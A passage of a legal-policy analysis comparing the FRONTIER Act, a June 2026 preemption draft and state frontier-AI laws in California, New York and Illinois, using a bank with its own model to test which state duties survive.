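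This could have saved part of the state laws that the sponsors expected to replace. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) listed the three frontier laws among those the draft would "federalize". But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the text does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it, so a court would have had to apply the general test to each duty. The duty to have a safety framework would probably have been preempted, because the framework governs decisions made during training. There is a good argument that a duty to report an accident with a model already in use would have survived.

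Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expected courts to look at what a state law does, not just its wording. The precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), about a California law on the treatment of pigs that couldn't walk. Federal law barred states from adding rules for slaughterhouses, and California had also banned the sale of the meat. The Supreme Court struck down the sales ban because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses. (California won a later case about pigs, *Ross*, where Congress had passed no such bar.) By the same logic, a state couldn't avoid preemption of a rule about training by rewriting it as a condition of sale. *One Pager GAAIA and Pre Deployment AI Law Preemption* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that opposes preemption, goes further and calls the three frontier laws development laws "by necessity", since only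 developers have the information. That argument is too broad, because a bank also has information about how its staff use a finished model, and a law requiring the bank to disclose it doesn't regulate how the bank trained the model.

The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids the problem. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. It defines a developer as a company that builds, trains or owns a model "for internal use or for use by a third party", so the bank is protected whether it is training the model or using it. The table compares what states could still do under each proposal.

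| Activity | State rules under the June draft | State rules under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model in-house | Barred if they specifically regulate development | Barred on the three subjects |
| Use of that model by staff | Probably allowed | Barred on the three subjects |
| Fine-tuning another company's model | Barred if they specifically regulate development | Probably barred on the three subjects |
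| Hosting another company's model | Allowed | Allowed if the host develops no models; otherwise arguable |
| Renting out chips | Arguable | Probably allowed |

The FRONTIER Act leaves room for dispute over whether states can regulate hosting by companies that also train models, because its definition of a developer excludes only a company that is "solely a deployer". Suppose a state required every host to report safety incidents. A small hosting firm would have to comply, but Google could object that it also trains models and is therefore a developer. The state would answer that the bill preserves its power over deployment, and that Google acts as a deployer when it hosts Claude. The state's answer seems better, but the drafters could have avoided the dispute by defining "developer" as a role a company plays rather than as a type of company.

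The FRONTIER Act's list does not include state laws that require cloud companies to check their customers, as SB 1047 would have. Such a law would probably survive preemption, but it would still face the constitutional objections to regulating rentals between out-of-state parties. Under the June draft, a cloud company could have argued that checks aimed at large training runs regulate development. But the draft defines development as acts that a developer performs or directs, and renting out a chip is the cloud company's own act.

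The word "new" in the FRONTIER Act is also ambiguous. A court would probably take it to mean additional to existing federal duties, though a state could argue that an obligation already in force when Congress acts isn't new. The first reading has more support because the bill also bars states from *enforcing* such laws, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names all three state acts as the target.

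Some state duties would still remain. The three subjects don't include whistleblower protection, so the bank would need an anonymous reporting channel wherever California or Illinois law applies to it. It is less clear whether the ownership filings in New York and Illinois would remain. They have little to do with catastrophic risk, but the bill's description of outside audits mentions "registration" as a condition of developing a model, which may be enough to bar them.

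### Protection without replacement duties

The FRONTIER Act's ban on state rules covers more companies than its federal duties do. The ban has no compute threshold, so a company that trains a model with 10^25 operations is exempt from state disclosure rules and has no federal duties under the Act. California's AB 1, which would lower the state threshold to that level, could not require frameworks, audits or incident reports from such companies. A new Commerce Department official could raise the federal thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

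The bar on state laws would take effect immediately, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. For up to a year, they might not have to publish a framework under either state or federal law. The bar also has no expiration date, unlike the one in the June draft.

For the bank, the bill would be closer to deregulation than to a transfer of regulation from the states to Washington. The bank would no longer have to publish a framework, submit confidential risk summaries or undergo the Illinois audit, but it would have a stricter duty to report incidents. That may be sensible for a company with one barely frontier-scale model and no outside users. But the exemption comes from a spending test designed to pick out the leading laboratories, and the same test would exempt a much riskier company that spent $900 million over three years.

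### Emergency orders

One part of the FRONTIER Act would reach both fine-tuners and compute providers. It would let the Secretary of Commerce order a frontier developer to suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals.

An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knows of the order and "acts in concert or participation" with them. Federal court rules use almost the same phrase for people who knowingly help a party defy an injunction. A cloud company that learned of an order and kept supplying chips to the suspended training run would therefore risk fines of up to $10 million a day. An individual who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years. The cloud company would have no duty to check customers beforehand.

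Unless the order said otherwise, it would also cover any fine-tuned version of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on the model's outputs, including the distilled models that the state laws miss. But the bill has separate lists for the models an order covers and the people it binds. If the bank had downloaded a laboratory's open weights and tuned them on its own, the order would cover its version, but the bank wouldn't be the developer named in the order and might not be acting in concert with that developer. The Secretary could name the bank directly only if the bank were a frontier developer. The provision would work much better against a model that the laboratory still hosts.

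Federal restrictions on a developer have already cut off downstream firms. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that this in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw public access altogether. Under the bill, federal officials could restrict a developer's model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders, which would come with written reasons and a right to a hearing.

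### State clauses that accept federal compliance

The clauses in the state laws that accept compliance with federal rules matter most if the federal government sets a standard without preempting the states, because a preemptive statute would make those clauses largely unnecessary.

California's clause covers only incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer then declares that it will follow the federal standard, and if it fails to, it breaks California law. New York's clause also covers only incident reporting and lets the state choose whether to use it. In both states the bank would still have to provide its framework and its summaries of internal risk.

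Illinois is the only state where a federal standard can replace the entire act. The federal standard must require audits as strict as the state's, so a rule that covers only reporting would not qualify.

The FRONTIER Act's annual audit is closely modelled on the Illinois one, with the same bans on financial ties and on fees that depend on the result. If Congress passed the bill without its preemption section, Illinois might well have to designate the federal audit as a substitute for its own. A large laboratory could then follow one set of rules. The bank might not benefit, because the federal audit requirement wouldn't apply to it, so it would have no federal audit to offer in place of the Illinois one. Even if it could volunteer for a federal audit, doing so would save it nothing.

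No state is known to have designated any federal standard, and there is no obvious candidate. Trump's June 2026 order set up voluntary cybersecurity and national security reviews of new models before release, but the reviews don't require companies to report incidents or undergo audits.

### One rule or several

The sponsors argue that developers need a single standard. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Peters contrasts uniform rules with a "fifty-state patchwork". The benefit of a single standard is modest for now, because the three existing laws don't conflict.

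Bullock's better argument for federal rules is that states lack the staff and expertise to administer such rules. Illinois lets developers choose and pay their own auditors and gives no agency explicit power to set detailed audit standards, and its auditors may end up competing to be lenient. The Commerce Department could license auditors and revoke their licences. It could also set minimum standards for safety frameworks, whereas California has to accept xAI's, which Bullock calls "barebones". This is a strong case for a federal regulator, but it doesn't show that Congress must also stop the states from doing more, since federal law often sets a minimum and lets states exceed it.

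State legislators and their allies reply that preemption turns a minimum standard into a maximum. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that states have acted as a backstop on technology while Congress has stalled. Bullock agreed that the June draft would do more harm than good as written, mainly because it would block state laws that don't yet exist. As models become more capable, states may want to pass laws in 2027 or 2028 that were politically impossible in 2026, and Congress may not act in their place. Bullock would accept narrower preemption, in which each federal duty replaces only the matching state duty.

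The FRONTIER Act comes close to that trade for the largest laboratories. It would come closer if it barred state rules only for companies that have the matching federal duty. California could then decide whether a bank with its own frontier model needs a safety framework.

### After the midterm elections

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill in the Senate, which would legally require AI developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would let the government block the release of unsafe models and would override state AI laws. It would apply to models with "the most advanced capabilities", a description that fits models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI but probably not a bank's model just above 10^26 operations.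 The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether the override would protect companies that the new duty didn't cover, or whether hosts or fine-tuners would have duties.

None of these proposals has displaced a state frontier law. The December 2025 order remains an instruction to federal agencies, and the March 2026 framework and the June draft have no legal force. LegiScan's bill record, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on 23 July and had seen no further action as of early September. Any bill that hasn't passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

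Democrats are set to control both chambers from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Thune will no longer lead the majority and Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee, so the Senate talks may have to start again under new leaders. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the elections could still lead to a federal standard. Any such law would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The New York and Illinois acts take effect on 1 January, two days before the new Congress meets.
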